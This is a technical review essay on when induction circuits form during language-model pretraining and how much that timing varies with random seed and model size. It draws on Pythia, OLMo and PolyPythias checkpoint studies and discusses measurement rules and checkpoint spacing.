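# How much the timing of in-context learning circuits varies with random seed and model size

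## Induction circuits, random seeds and the time of emergence

Large language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Early in training, they become able to continue patterns that have already appeared in their input, so they can complete a name more easily the second time it occurs in a document. Much of this ability comes from a small arrangement of components called an induction circuit. The circuit forms over a fairly short stretch of training, and its formation is one of the best-documented abrupt changes inside a neural network.

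An induction circuit may form earlier or later in training if a developer retrains the model with a different random seed or trains a larger model on the same text. Researchers have measured this variation in publicly released models, in training runs made for the purpose, and in toy tasks small enough to repeat many times. Theorists have also described training with simplified equations that contain no randomness, but it is not obvious that such equations can account for differences between runs.

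### How the circuit copies

The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, treats a text as a row of positions, one per token. Each position carries a list of numbers to which successive layers add. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of their contents to the current position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, explains the algebra in terms of a query, a key and a value at every position. The match between one position's query and another's key sets the weight, and the value determines what the head copies. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight.

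In the sequence A B C A, the context suggests that the next token is B. To predict it, an attention head at the last position would have to attend to the token after the first A. But the attention weight on a position depends only on what that position and the current one contain, and before any attention has taken place, the B position contains no information about the token before it. The circuit therefore needs two heads, in different layers.

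The previous-token head sits in an earlier layer than the induction head. At every position, it attends to the position immediately before and copies information about the token there. In the sequence A B C A, position 2 then holds B and the information that A came before it, while position 3 holds C and the information that B came before it. At position 4 the current token is A, so the induction head's query matches position 2, which is marked as "preceded by A". The head attends there, copies B, and raises the probability of B as the next token. If the text continues A B C A B, the same two steps at position 5 produce C. The procedure doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, so it works on random strings as well as on English.

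Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this account by changing the architecture. They let each head blend the previous position's key into the current position's key, so induction no longer required a separate previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models went through the transition, which they otherwise never do, and two-layer models went through it earlier than unmodified controls. This suggests that forming a working previous-token head accounts for part of the delay in ordinary models.

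In a replication printed with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that two-layer models often had just one previous-token head and one induction head. Replacing the previous-token head's attention pattern with attention to exactly the preceding token recovered 99% of the increase in loss from deleting the head. For the induction head, a simple idealised pattern recovered only about 65%, partly because the real head also matched on two preceding tokens. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism for the same behaviour, in which the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after it.

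### The first account of an abrupt transition

The same group had described induction heads in 2021. In the 2022 paper, they tracked the heads through training in 34 models of up to 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This gap stayed below 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error), then rose to about 0.4 nats in a narrow window early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and hardly changed afterwards. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve showed a small bump there.

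The change is visible in predictions of individual words. After the transition, one model became much better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of a Harry Potter novel, because the name had appeared earlier in the text. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) notes that the transition has become a standard reference point for claims about sudden change in training. But Olsson and colleagues' evidence about its timing is limited, because they trained each model once, and every model trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order. They repeated the small models on a second dataset and saw the transition develop in the same way, but they did not repeat any model with a different random seed. Agreement between models that share a data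 order is weaker evidence for a fixed time of emergence than agreement between independent runs. In the small models, the learning rate was also still rising during part of the window, which may have helped make their transitions happen at similar times.

Later work disputes how much induction heads contribute to few-shot learning, which means picking up a task from a handful of examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models and found that few-shot learning depends mainly on a different set of heads, some of which start out as induction heads.

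### The prefix-matching score

To date the circuit, researchers first need a number that says how far it has formed. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on random tokens shown more than once, where only the repetition can help. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise that token's probability. The prefix-matching score covers the attention part alone. For a random sequence of *n* tokens shown twice, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write it as

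$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha\left(x_i,\; x_{i-(n-1)}\right)$$

where α(x_i, x_j) is the weight the head puts on position *j* when it processes position *i*. Going back *n* places from *i* would land on the earlier copy of the same token. Going back *n* − 1 places lands on the token after it.

With *n* = 3, the test sequence is A B C A B C, and the sum runs over positions 4, 5 and 6. The correct targets are position 2 (the B after the first A), position 3 (the C after the first B) and position 4 (the A after the first C). If a head gives those targets weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its score is 2.1 divided by 3, or 0.7. A head that does no matching and spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier positions gives the targets weights of 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, and scores about 0.21.

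Longer sequences lower that chance level. At *n* = 50, the usual choice, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014. High chance scores are again a problem in models with very short inputs. Aoyama and colleagues calculated that with a context of four tokens, attention to the target must reach 0.72 to count as better than chance at the 1% level.

Papers measure induction heads differently, even when their scores share a name. Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 random tokens four times and averaged over 10 such sequences, whereas Yin and Steinhardt repeated 50 tokens twice, averaged over 1,000 sequences and divided by the head's total attention. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a labelling task and measured "induction strength", the attention on the correct label in the context minus the attention on the incorrect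 one. A high prefix-matching score also does not guarantee copying, since Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models that matched prefixes well but had a negative copying score.

### Rules for dating emergence

A score recorded at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model) gives a curve, and turning the curve into a date takes a further choice. Three rules matter most here:

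- **First bend.** Aoyama and colleagues fit three joined straight lines to the prefix-matching curve, for the flat start, the climb and the final plateau. The joint between the flat start and the climb is the emergence time.
- **Threshold crossing.** The emergence time is the first checkpoint at which the score exceeds a chosen value.
- **Rise in copying accuracy.** This rule sets individual heads aside and uses the whole model's output: how often its top prediction on the repeated half of the sequence is the right token. The emergence time is the point where that accuracy takes off.

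In an invented run, the best head's score stays at 0.02 until step 1,000 and then climbs in a straight line to 0.8 at step 2,000. The first bend is at step 1,000, while the score crosses a threshold of 0.2 at about step 1,230 and a threshold of 0.5 at about step 1,615. If a second run starts to climb at the same step but takes twice as long, the two runs have the same emergence time by the first-bend rule but differ by more than 600 steps by the 0.5 threshold. The choice of rule therefore affects both the average emergence time and how much runs appear to differ. Real curves do vary in this way. When Aoyama and colleagues changed how many stretches of training text contained repeated word pairs, the slope of the climb changed clearly but the first bend did not.

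Copying accuracy tends to rise last, because a correct token that moves from 50,257th place to second in the model's ranking still counts as a miss. In one 125-million-parameter model, trained on batches of 16 sequences of 128 tokens, accuracy seemed to lag only slightly behind prefix matching. The equations that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to 35 models imply a wider gap for that batch size and sequence length, with the bend in prefix matching at roughly 10,000 training steps and the bend in accuracy at 48,000. For batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the two bends nearly coincide, at roughly 410 and 450 steps, so no constant correction can convert one date into the other. Accuracy can also miss the change entirely, as it did with a batch size of 512, where the model appeared not to have learned copying even though the average rank of the correct token suddenly improved.

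Even under a single rule for dating emergence, the measured date can vary. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that emergence times differ between test samples of the same task, so the date can depend on which sequence is tested. It can also depend on whether a study tracks the best head or the whole model. Barez and colleagues point out that in controlled settings many heads develop induction-like behaviour gradually, and the sharp change appears only when their contributions add up. Checkpoint spacing also limits precision. Olsson and colleagues saved their small models every 50 steps but their large ones at doubling intervals, which pins a date down only to within a factor of two.

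### What a seed fixes

Training software draws its random numbers from a generator that produces the same series whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. In language-model training, these random numbers mainly determine the model's small initial weights, the order in which documents arrive, and how the software packs them end to end into fixed-length sequences. Packing matters for induction because copying from an earlier occurrence of a phrase can reduce the model's loss only if both occurrences are in the same sequence.

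Some training code uses a single seed for everything. Other code has an initialisation seed for the weights and a separate data seed for order and packing, so that an experimenter can vary one and hold the other still. The distinction matters a good deal for what follows. If two runs differ in both respects and their circuits form at different times, nobody can tell which difference was responsible. (Two runs with identical seeds can still drift apart slightly, because parallel hardware does not always add numbers in the same order.)

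Some evidence suggests that no particular sample or batch triggers the circuit's formation. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over the whole run, with no cluster at the transition. Influential samples from earlier or later stages worked better than random ones when placed in the transition window, and the heads kept developing even with 95% of the window's samples masked. Data order could still affect when the circuit emerges, since a steady accumulation might run a little faster under one ordering than another.

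### Gradient flow and the central question

At each step of ordinary training, the software computes the gradient of the loss on one batch, the direction in which the loss changes fastest, and moves the weights a short way downhill. Plain gradient descent on batches has the form

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\left(\nabla L(\theta_k) + \xi_k\right)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, η for the step size and ∇L for the average gradient over all the data. The term ξ is the gradient noise, the random difference between this batch's gradient and that average.

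Gradient flow is what remains when both the step size and the noise go to zero:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta), \qquad \theta(0) = \theta_0$$

The two limits are related. Covering a training time *t* with step size η takes *t*/η steps. If the noise is independent from step to step with variance σ², each step adds η²σ² to the variance of the weights, for a total of ησ²*t*, which goes to zero as η does. In that limit, training follows a smooth path down the loss surface. For a smooth loss, each starting point has exactly one such path, so the initial weights θ₀ determine everything that happens afterwards, including when any chosen score crosses any chosen threshold.

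A deterministic model of training can predict different emergence times for different runs because the time is a function of the starting weights, T(θ₀). Random starting weights therefore produce random times. For simplified attention networks, theorists have derived formulas for the emergence time from given starting weights. Changing the number of parameters changes both the equation and the typical starting point, so the emergence time under gradient flow can also differ between model sizes.

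Under gradient flow, two runs that start from the same weights and see the same data in a different order cannot differ, because the average gradient does not depend on the order. Packing is a partial exception, since packing a finite collection of documents differently changes the sequences themselves and therefore, very slightly, the loss.

The central question is how much of the spread in emergence times comes from the initialisation seed and how much from the data seed. The natural measure is the relative spread, which is the standard deviation of the emergence times divided by their mean. For example, if the circuit emerges at steps 900, 1,000 and 1,100 in three runs, the relative spread is 10%. Equations without randomness may be enough to explain the timing if nearly all of the spread disappears when the initial weights are held fixed. If a substantial part remains, the explanation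 has to include gradient noise or the finite step size.

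## Single training runs compared across model sizes

The cheapest way to test whether larger models acquire the induction circuit sooner is to use existing training runs. Some developers publish checkpoints from throughout a run, known as a checkpoint suite, and researchers can score the attention heads in each checkpoint. In studies of these suites, the circuit consistently appears very early in training at every model size. The suites provide weaker evidence on whether size affects the timing, because developers save checkpoints far apart and usually train each size only once.

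### Pythia from 70 million to 12 billion parameters

Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same dataset for 300 billion tokens each. Every size has 154 checkpoints: the untrained model, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step covers 2.1 million tokens at every size, so step 1,000 comes after 2.1 billion tokens.

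*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed the whole suite on four small language tasks. It tested behaviour in models of up to 12 billion parameters and examined the internals of those up to 2.8 billion. In one task, indirect object identification, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should prefer "Mary" to "John". In another, greater-than, the model has to give a plausible final year for a war that began in 1732. Induction heads contribute to both tasks.

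To score the heads, Tigges and colleagues first looked for each task's circuit at each checkpoint. They used an automatic method to estimate how much each connection in the model mattered to the task, then searched for the smallest set of top-ranked connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance while all the others carried activations from a misleading prompt. They gave each attention head in that set an induction score, a version of the prefix-matching score, then added up the scores and normalised the total across the model's own checkpoints.

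The normalisation makes sense because larger models tend to spread the same role over more heads, but it means the curves compare timing and not strength. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that circuits found before a model can do the task are generally not meaningful. If an induction head forms before the model can do the task, the search may miss it at first, and the curve would then show when the model began using the head for the task rather than when the head first appeared.

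In most of the models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and the greater-than ability followed immediately. Yin and Steinhardt found similar timing using induction scores, without looking for circuits. They averaged the scores of the top 2% of heads at eight checkpoints in seven Pythia models, and induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 in all seven models. The heads they consider more important for few-shot learning did not appear until around step 16,000.

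Name-mover heads, which find the correct name in the indirect object task and copy it to the end of the sentence, emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training. Tigges and colleagues scored these heads differently, by simulating a head that attends perfectly to a name and counting how often that name would then be among the model's top five predictions.

Models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the indirect object task fastest. Oddly, the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models had learning curves more like that of the 160-million model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the necessary heads can form only so fast, even in a large model. This limit might explain why the 2.8-billion model learned no faster than the 410-million one, but it doesn't explain why the largest models were slower. They left the two largest models out of the circuit analysis because of the compute it required,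 so they could not check whether name-mover heads formed late in those models. The comparison used 70 prompts and one training run at each size.

Tigges and colleagues present their timing of induction heads as a replication of Olsson and colleagues, whose window they quote as 2 to 5 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues quote it as 1 to 3 billion, and Barez and colleagues as 2.5 to 5 billion, which matches the original paper. Olsson and colleagues set the window using the slope of the in-context learning score. Pythia's induction heads therefore seem to appear at about the start of the original window or slightly before it. This is only a slight conflict, since the two groups used different scores and the timing also depends on batch size and context length.

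### Three models with about a billion active parameters

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, by Yongzhong Xu, compares three models of similar size from different families: Pythia 1B, and OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, but it uses only about 1 billion of them for any one token. Xu says the comparison covers ten checkpoints of each model, but the paper's list has only eight for OLMoE.

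The test used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each contained a random pair A B surrounded by filler, with A appearing again at the end. For every head, Xu divided the attention from the second A to B by a baseline for the other positions, and called this ratio selectivity. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if its selectivity was at least 50, and as part of the previous-token circuit if it was at least 100. If the baseline is the average over the other 255 positions, a selectivity of 50 means that about a sixth of the head's attention goes to B.

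If induction counts as formed once at least three heads reach 50, it formed at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B, 23 billion in OLMo 1B and 20 billion in OLMoE. The OLMo figures are three to four times Pythia's, but each figure marks only the first sampled checkpoint at which the model passed. For OLMoE, 20 billion tokens is also the earliest public checkpoint, so its circuit could have formed at any time before then.

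The Pythia date is also too late, because Xu's main sample skips the checkpoints EleutherAI published between step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) and step 3,000 (6.3 billion). In a separate check on measurement noise, Xu found a head with a selectivity of 125 at step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens). No head had passed the threshold at step 512, so the first one must have crossed it between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens, which fits the results from Tigges and colleagues. Selectivity had probably started rising by 1.07 billion tokens. The head that was strongest at the end of training had a selectivity of 0.2 at 0.54 billion tokens and 3.9 at 1.07 billion, while random targets at later checkpoints rarely scored above about 2.

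Another score, the participation ratio, rises even earlier for the same head. It roughly counts how many independent directions a head's output uses across the test sequences. Xu found that it rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, before the head showed any preference for the induction target. Xu reads this as a general sign that a head is becoming specialised, so the ratio isn't enough on its own to date induction.

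In OLMo 1B the third head passed between 10 and 23 billion tokens, whereas Pythia 1B had at least five by 6.3 billion. This looks like a real difference, though the rule is stricter for OLMo, whose final circuit has only three heads. The timing of OLMo's first head is less clear. Xu's analysis of how the circuit changes puts it at about 10 billion tokens, but the figures for how soon the final heads appeared imply that one was already present at 2 billion, the first public checkpoint.

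Counting heads can also make the two halves of the circuit appear to form in the wrong order. A single previous-token head, the first half of the circuit, can be enough for induction, so the point at which a model has 30 of them is weak evidence of when the circuit could first work. OLMo 1B did not have 30 previous-token heads with a selectivity of 30 or more until 117 billion tokens, long after its induction heads appeared.

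### Heads that join and leave the circuit

A formation date also depends on whether a researcher tracks the heads that do induction at each checkpoint or those that do it in the finished model. Xu screened every head at each checkpoint and compared the heads that passed when induction first appeared with those that passed at the end of training. The number of heads in both sets, divided by the number in either, was 0.33 for Pythia 1B, 0.33 for OLMo 1B and 0.29 for OLMoE. This ratio stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the selectivity threshold from 30 to 100, so heads with selectivity near 50 cannot account for the turnover.

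In OLMo 1B, heads joined the circuit but none left. The other two models lost some of their strongest early heads. The selectivities of OLMoE's top two heads fell from 165 and 156 at the first checkpoint to 3 and 1 by the end of training. In Pythia 1B, one head fell from 164 to around the threshold of 50, while another that was absent at the start reached 113.

Xu then deleted the output of the departing heads to see whether they had stopped contributing. In Pythia 1B, deleting three of them lowered accuracy on the induction test by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit formed, but had no measurable effect at the end of training. By then, these three had become attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token and do little else.

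In OLMoE, by contrast, deleting one head whose selectivity had fallen from 156 to 1 still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, at a stage when the model's total accuracy on this difficult test was only 4 to 5%. The head had switched to attending from a token to that token's previous occurrence, which Xu regards as another step of the induction process. A low selectivity score therefore doesn't prove that a head has left the circuit.

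Tigges and colleagues had already seen attention heads gain and lose roles in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. One name-mover head acquired its role after 4 billion tokens and abruptly lost it at 30 billion. The model could still do the task, and the steps of the circuit kept roughly the same importance even as individual heads changed. In larger models, the set of components in each circuit was generally more stable.

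Tracing the induction heads of a finished model back through training can date the circuit too late, because it misses heads that performed induction earlier and then stopped. In Pythia 1B, the date based on the late-joining head would fall well after the model could already do induction. Screening all the heads at every checkpoint avoids this problem. It is also the better method for comparing sizes or seeds, since induction may not form in the same heads in different runs.

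### Copying, withholding and retrieval in OLMo-2

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies a more demanding use of earlier text. Its prompts list sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after a sentence about food and "bar" after a film review, and end with a new sentence that needs a label. The model has to recognise the new sentence's class and retrieve the label used for that class. Induction in the narrow sense is not enough, because the new sentence does not repeat an earlier one.

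Gao and Gao ran these prompts on six checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, starting at 21 billion tokens, and five of OLMo-2 7B, starting at 42 billion. OLMo-2 is a newer family from Ai2. Each prompt contained four examples. At every checkpoint, they used 30 prompts in which two labels each appeared twice and 30 in which all four labels were different, and they looked for three abilities.

Both models copied repeated labels at the first checkpoint, but they did not necessarily choose the correct one. At 21 billion tokens, the 1B model favoured the correct label over the other by only 0.11 nats, making it about 1.1 times as likely. Removing 16 heads that detect repeated tokens moved the difference to −1.96 nats, so the behaviour did depend on particular heads.

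The other two abilities depended on size. On prompts where no label repeated, a mature model tends to predict something other than the labels. The 1B model gave a label on 60 to 73% of these prompts at its first three checkpoints and on 3 to 17% at its last three, so this behavior appeared between 315 and 839 billion tokens. The 7B model gave a label on just 17% by 42 billion tokens. Retrieving a label by class, measured on the same prompts, appeared in the 7B model by 630 billion tokens but did not appear in the 1B model within 4 trillion.

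The results show an order of development but not when induction heads formed, because Gao and Gao did not track a prefix-matching score through training. If the copying depends on induction heads, the results imply only that those heads formed before 21 billion tokens in one model and before 42 billion in the other. Pythia-1.4B performed at chance on the task at all six checkpoints they tested, so the order has not been confirmed in a second model family.

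### What checkpoint spacing allows

Checkpoints narrow a threshold crossing only to the gap between two saved steps. Interpolating would mean assuming a shape for the curve, which is risky when the whole climb may fit inside the gap. The useful quantity is therefore the size of the gap near the expected date. For the suites discussed so far, the gaps look like this:

| Series | Intervals near the start of training, in billions of tokens | What it can show about induction |
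|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 0.54 to 1.07; 1.07 to 2.1; 2.1 to 4.2 | A date to within a factor of about two |
| OLMo 1B, as Xu sampled it | 0 to 2; 2 to 10; 10 to 23 | A date only for heads that form after 2 billion, to within a factor of two to five |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0 to 20; 20 to 41 | Only that it formed before 20 billion |
| OLMo-2 1B, original run | 0 to 21; 21 to 42; 42 to 63 | At most, that it formed before 21 billion |
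| OLMo-2 7B, as Gao and Gao sampled it | 0 to 42 | At most, that it formed before 42 billion |

Only Pythia has checkpoints from both before and after the circuits probably form. Aoyama and colleagues reached the same conclusion when choosing models for their follow-up analysis. They put OLMo's first checkpoint at about 4 billion tokens, while Xu puts OLMo 1B's at 2 billion, presumably because OLMo releases differ in batch size. Even at 2 billion tokens, the first checkpoint may come too late to show the circuits forming.

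Even Pythia's checkpoint spacing can hide substantial differences in timing. If many runs of one model acquired induction at times spread evenly between steps 512 and 1,000, the relative spread would be about 19%, yet every run would pass the threshold at the same checkpoint and receive the same date. Similarly, a model of one size could take nearly twice as long as a model of another and still appear to acquire induction at the same time. When Tigges and colleagues or Yin and Steinhardt find agreement across Pythia sizes, they show that the dates are close on this coarse scale, but size could still affect timing.

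Newer OLMo releases help only a little. Ai2 states that it provides OLMo 2 checkpoints at least every 1,000 training steps. It has also published *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, a set of checkpoints from a rerun of the start of training, which fills in part of the long gap before 21 billion tokens. But each step covers 2.1 million tokens, so a checkpoint at step 1,000 falls at 2.1 billion tokens, while the rule Aoyama and colleagues fitted to batch size and context length would put the start of the climb below 1 billion. If the circuit is already present at step 1,000, the new checkpoints will give a much better upper limit on when it formed, but they still won't date its formation.

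Ai2 started the rerun from the original model's step-0 weights, so it is not a second seed either, and Ai2 warns that its performance may differ slightly. Researchers can compare the two runs at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, where both have checkpoints. But induction has probably formed long before then, so a small shift in its timing would not be visible.

Researchers who need a more precise date can train a model themselves and save it more often, which is practical for small models but expensive for large ones. The public checkpoints of Pythia-14M gave only a rough signal, so *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses a new run of that model with a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* also divides training into 100-step intervals, and places the sharp rise in induction scores between steps 1,400 and 1,500. At that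 point, 100 steps is about 7% of the training so far, whereas the step count nearly doubles between the public Pythia checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000.

### Why one run per size is not enough

Better spacing would not solve the other problem with these comparisons. Let μ be the average emergence time for a given size over all possible seeds, and let ε be the amount by which one particular run differs from that average. The difference between a large and a small model is then

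$$T_{\text{large}} - T_{\text{small}} = \left(\mu_{\text{large}} - \mu_{\text{small}}\right) + \left(\varepsilon_{\text{large}} - \varepsilon_{\text{small}}\right)$$

The first bracket is the effect of size and the second is the effect of the seeds. With one run per size, a researcher observes only their total. If the relative spread at each size were 10% and the runs were independent, the second bracket would have a standard deviation of about 14% of the emergence time. Two runs could easily differ by 14% even if the average emergence time were the same at both sizes. They could also show no difference because the seeds happened to cancel a real effect of size. The researcher can't tell which case applies, because the spread can't be estimated from one run per size.

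Pythia 6.9B and 12B learned the indirect object task slowly, but with only one run of each, the cause is unclear. It may be their size, two unlucky runs, or something else that changed with size, such as the learning rate. Bad luck is somewhat less likely because both of the largest models were slow, although EleutherAI gave every Pythia model the same data order, so the two runs were not fully independent. Xu acknowledges this limitation and describes the timings for the three billion-parameter models as what those particular runs produced.

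Some differences between model sizes are large enough that seeds alone seem unlikely to explain them. OLMo-2 7B had started withholding labels by 42 billion training tokens, while the 1B model still had not at 315 billion, a gap of at least a factor of seven. However, the 7B model trained on about twice as many tokens per step, so the two runs differ in batch size as well as parameter count. The result also gives no reason to expect a similar gap for induction heads, which both models probably formed before the earliest available checkpoint.

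The agreement between Pythia sizes is better evidence about seeds than their differences are. Models of different sizes start from different weights because their weight matrices have different shapes. If initial weights often changed the timing of induction by a factor of five, it would probably not have appeared near step 1,000 at every size. This argues against a very large effect of initialisation in this family with these training settings, but a relative spread of 10 or 20% is still possible. The comparison gives no information about the data seed, because every size saw the data in the same order. Measuring either effect requires training the same size several times, as EleutherAI and its collaborators later did for the smaller Pythia models in the PolyPythias runs.

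## Repeated pretraining runs with different seeds

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained each of the five smallest Pythia models nine more times, with a new seed each time. They did not score induction heads in the new runs, but later studies have used the runs to determine when previous-token heads form, which are the first half of the induction circuit.

### Fifty runs at five sizes

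Counting the original models, PolyPythias has ten runs at each of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Every run has the same length and the same 154 checkpoints as the original suite, so the checkpoints around the time induction forms are still at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000.

Van der Wal and colleagues kept the code and hyperparameters the same and changed the seed, which sets both the initial weights and the data order. The training software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so changing the seed changes the contents of the sequences as well as their order.

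Earlier collections of repeated runs were smaller or less open. The paper mentions ten GPT-2 runs at two sizes with 600 checkpoints each, and ten 7-billion-parameter models whose checkpoints were not public.

There is a problem with seed 0, the original run, at the two smallest sizes. The paper says that every run used the standard version of the Pile, the text collection behind Pythia. But on the collection page for EleutherAI's *PolyPythias*, the models in the seed-0 position at 14M and 31M are now "deduped" ones, which trained on a version of the Pile without duplicate documents. The card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* says that this model saw only the deduplicated text. Pythia Paths, an independent set of notes on the suite, traced the archived seed-0 test results at both sizes to these models, and reports that their names changed in late February 2026. (The notes say that standard-Pile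 models now exist under the old names, while the 14M card says there is no such version.)

At 14M and 31M, then, a difference between seed 0 and the other seeds could come from the data rather than the seed. This affects the agreement scores below, which use seed 0 as the reference, but not studies that use only seeds 1 to 9. The data difference probably has little effect on induction, because removing duplicate documents doesn't remove the repetition within each document.

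Pythia Paths also reports that the 6.9-billion-parameter and 12-billion-parameter models used a different initialisation from the smaller ones. This is another possible reason, besides size and chance, that those two were slow to learn the indirect object task.

### Agreement between seeds during training

Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers to multiple-choice questions with those of seed 0 at the same checkpoint. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

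$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the two runs give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means the runs agree on 62.5% of the questions.

On two sets of school science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Induction heads also appear around step 1,000, but the paper suggests that kappa probably peaked then because models this early in training all pick the same wrong default answers, not because the runs reach the same stage of development together.

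Van der Wal and colleagues say that core functions emerge at a consistent stage regardless of seed or model size. Their evidence is that accuracy starts to improve around step 1,000 in every run, which is about when Olsson and colleagues and Tigges and colleagues found circuits forming. But those two groups studied one run per model, so no circuit measurements support the claim about seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues acknowledge this and leave studying the formation of induction heads in each seed to future work.

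Their accuracy measurements are also too far apart to show small differences in timing. Near the relevant stage, they tested only at steps 512, 1,000 and 3,000, so a run that improved at step 1,100 would look the same as one that improved at step 2,900.

### Training maps

In the same paper, van der Wal and colleagues also looked for stages of training in the weights themselves. At each checkpoint, they computed 14 summary statistics, such as the average size and sparsity of the weight matrices. They fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics, which assumes that a run is always in one of a few hidden states, each with its own typical statistics, and estimates when the run moves from one state to another. They call the sequence of states a training map. When the model has five states, a stable run passes through them in order, making four transitions.

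The table gives the average step at which each transition occurs across seeds, in thousands, with the standard deviation. The 410M figures exclude two unstable runs. The last column gives the relative spread of the first transition.

| Size | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Relative spread of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 | 14% |
| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 | 10% |
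| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 | 10% |
| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 | 0% |
| 410M | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 | 126% |

(The paper's text puts the second and third transitions between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which doesn't match these dates.)

Most of these transitions come well after induction heads appear, so their timing doesn't show when the circuit forms. For the three smallest models, though, they suggest that the seed can shift an early transition in ordinary pretraining by roughly 10 to 14%. The zero variation at 160M means only that every run changed state at the same checkpoint. Those checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the runs could have changed at quite different times between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

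The 410M result is strange because, even without the unstable runs, the standard deviation of the first transition's timing is larger than its mean. At least one run must have made that transition far later than most of the others. The authors do not explain this. It could be a real difference between seeds or an artifact of the method. A model with five states will divide even a smooth drift in the weights into segments, and where the divisions fall may depend on small details.

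The statistics also describe the whole network, so a change in two of a 410M model's 384 attention heads would hardly register. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest looking for links between the transitions and circuit formation, but they warn that the early transitions may be too similar across seeds for such a comparison to work.

### Two unstable runs at 410M

Seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model went wrong during training. They were the only runs whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and the only ones with sudden spikes in the training loss. In their training maps, both runs entered the third state too early, never made the usual move to the fourth, and later fell back to an earlier state.

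The weights of these runs looked unusual long before their accuracy dropped. But the maps are little use as an early warning, because van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably.

These results don't show whether induction formed at an unusual time in the two unstable runs. Anyone who measures the spread at 410M should probably report it with and without those runs, since two outliers out of ten can dominate a standard deviation. Studies with one run per size also risk relying on an unstable run. Judging by these ten, a single 410M run would have had about a one-in-five chance of being unstable.

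### Previous-token heads in nine seeds

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured part of the induction circuit directly. The study covers nine seeds each of the 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M models, which read sentences from ten English stories. For a sentence of *n* tokens, the score of head *h* is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\, i-1)$$

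where A_h(i, i−1) is the attention from token *i* to the token before it. The score is the average share of its attention that the head gives to the previous token. At each checkpoint, Trott recorded the highest score of any head in the model.

The best head began attending strongly to the previous token at around step 1,000, or 2 billion training tokens, and different seeds of the same model followed very similar curves. A single curve that did not depend on model size or seed explained 95% of the variance in the scores. In the 14M model, the choice of story barely affected the timing.

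In single Pythia runs, induction heads appear at about the same step as previous-token heads. These checkpoints therefore can't show how long a previous-token head exists before an induction head starts to use it, or whether that delay varies with the seed. Trott also measured only where the previous-token heads attend, and did not test whether an induction head uses the output of any of them.

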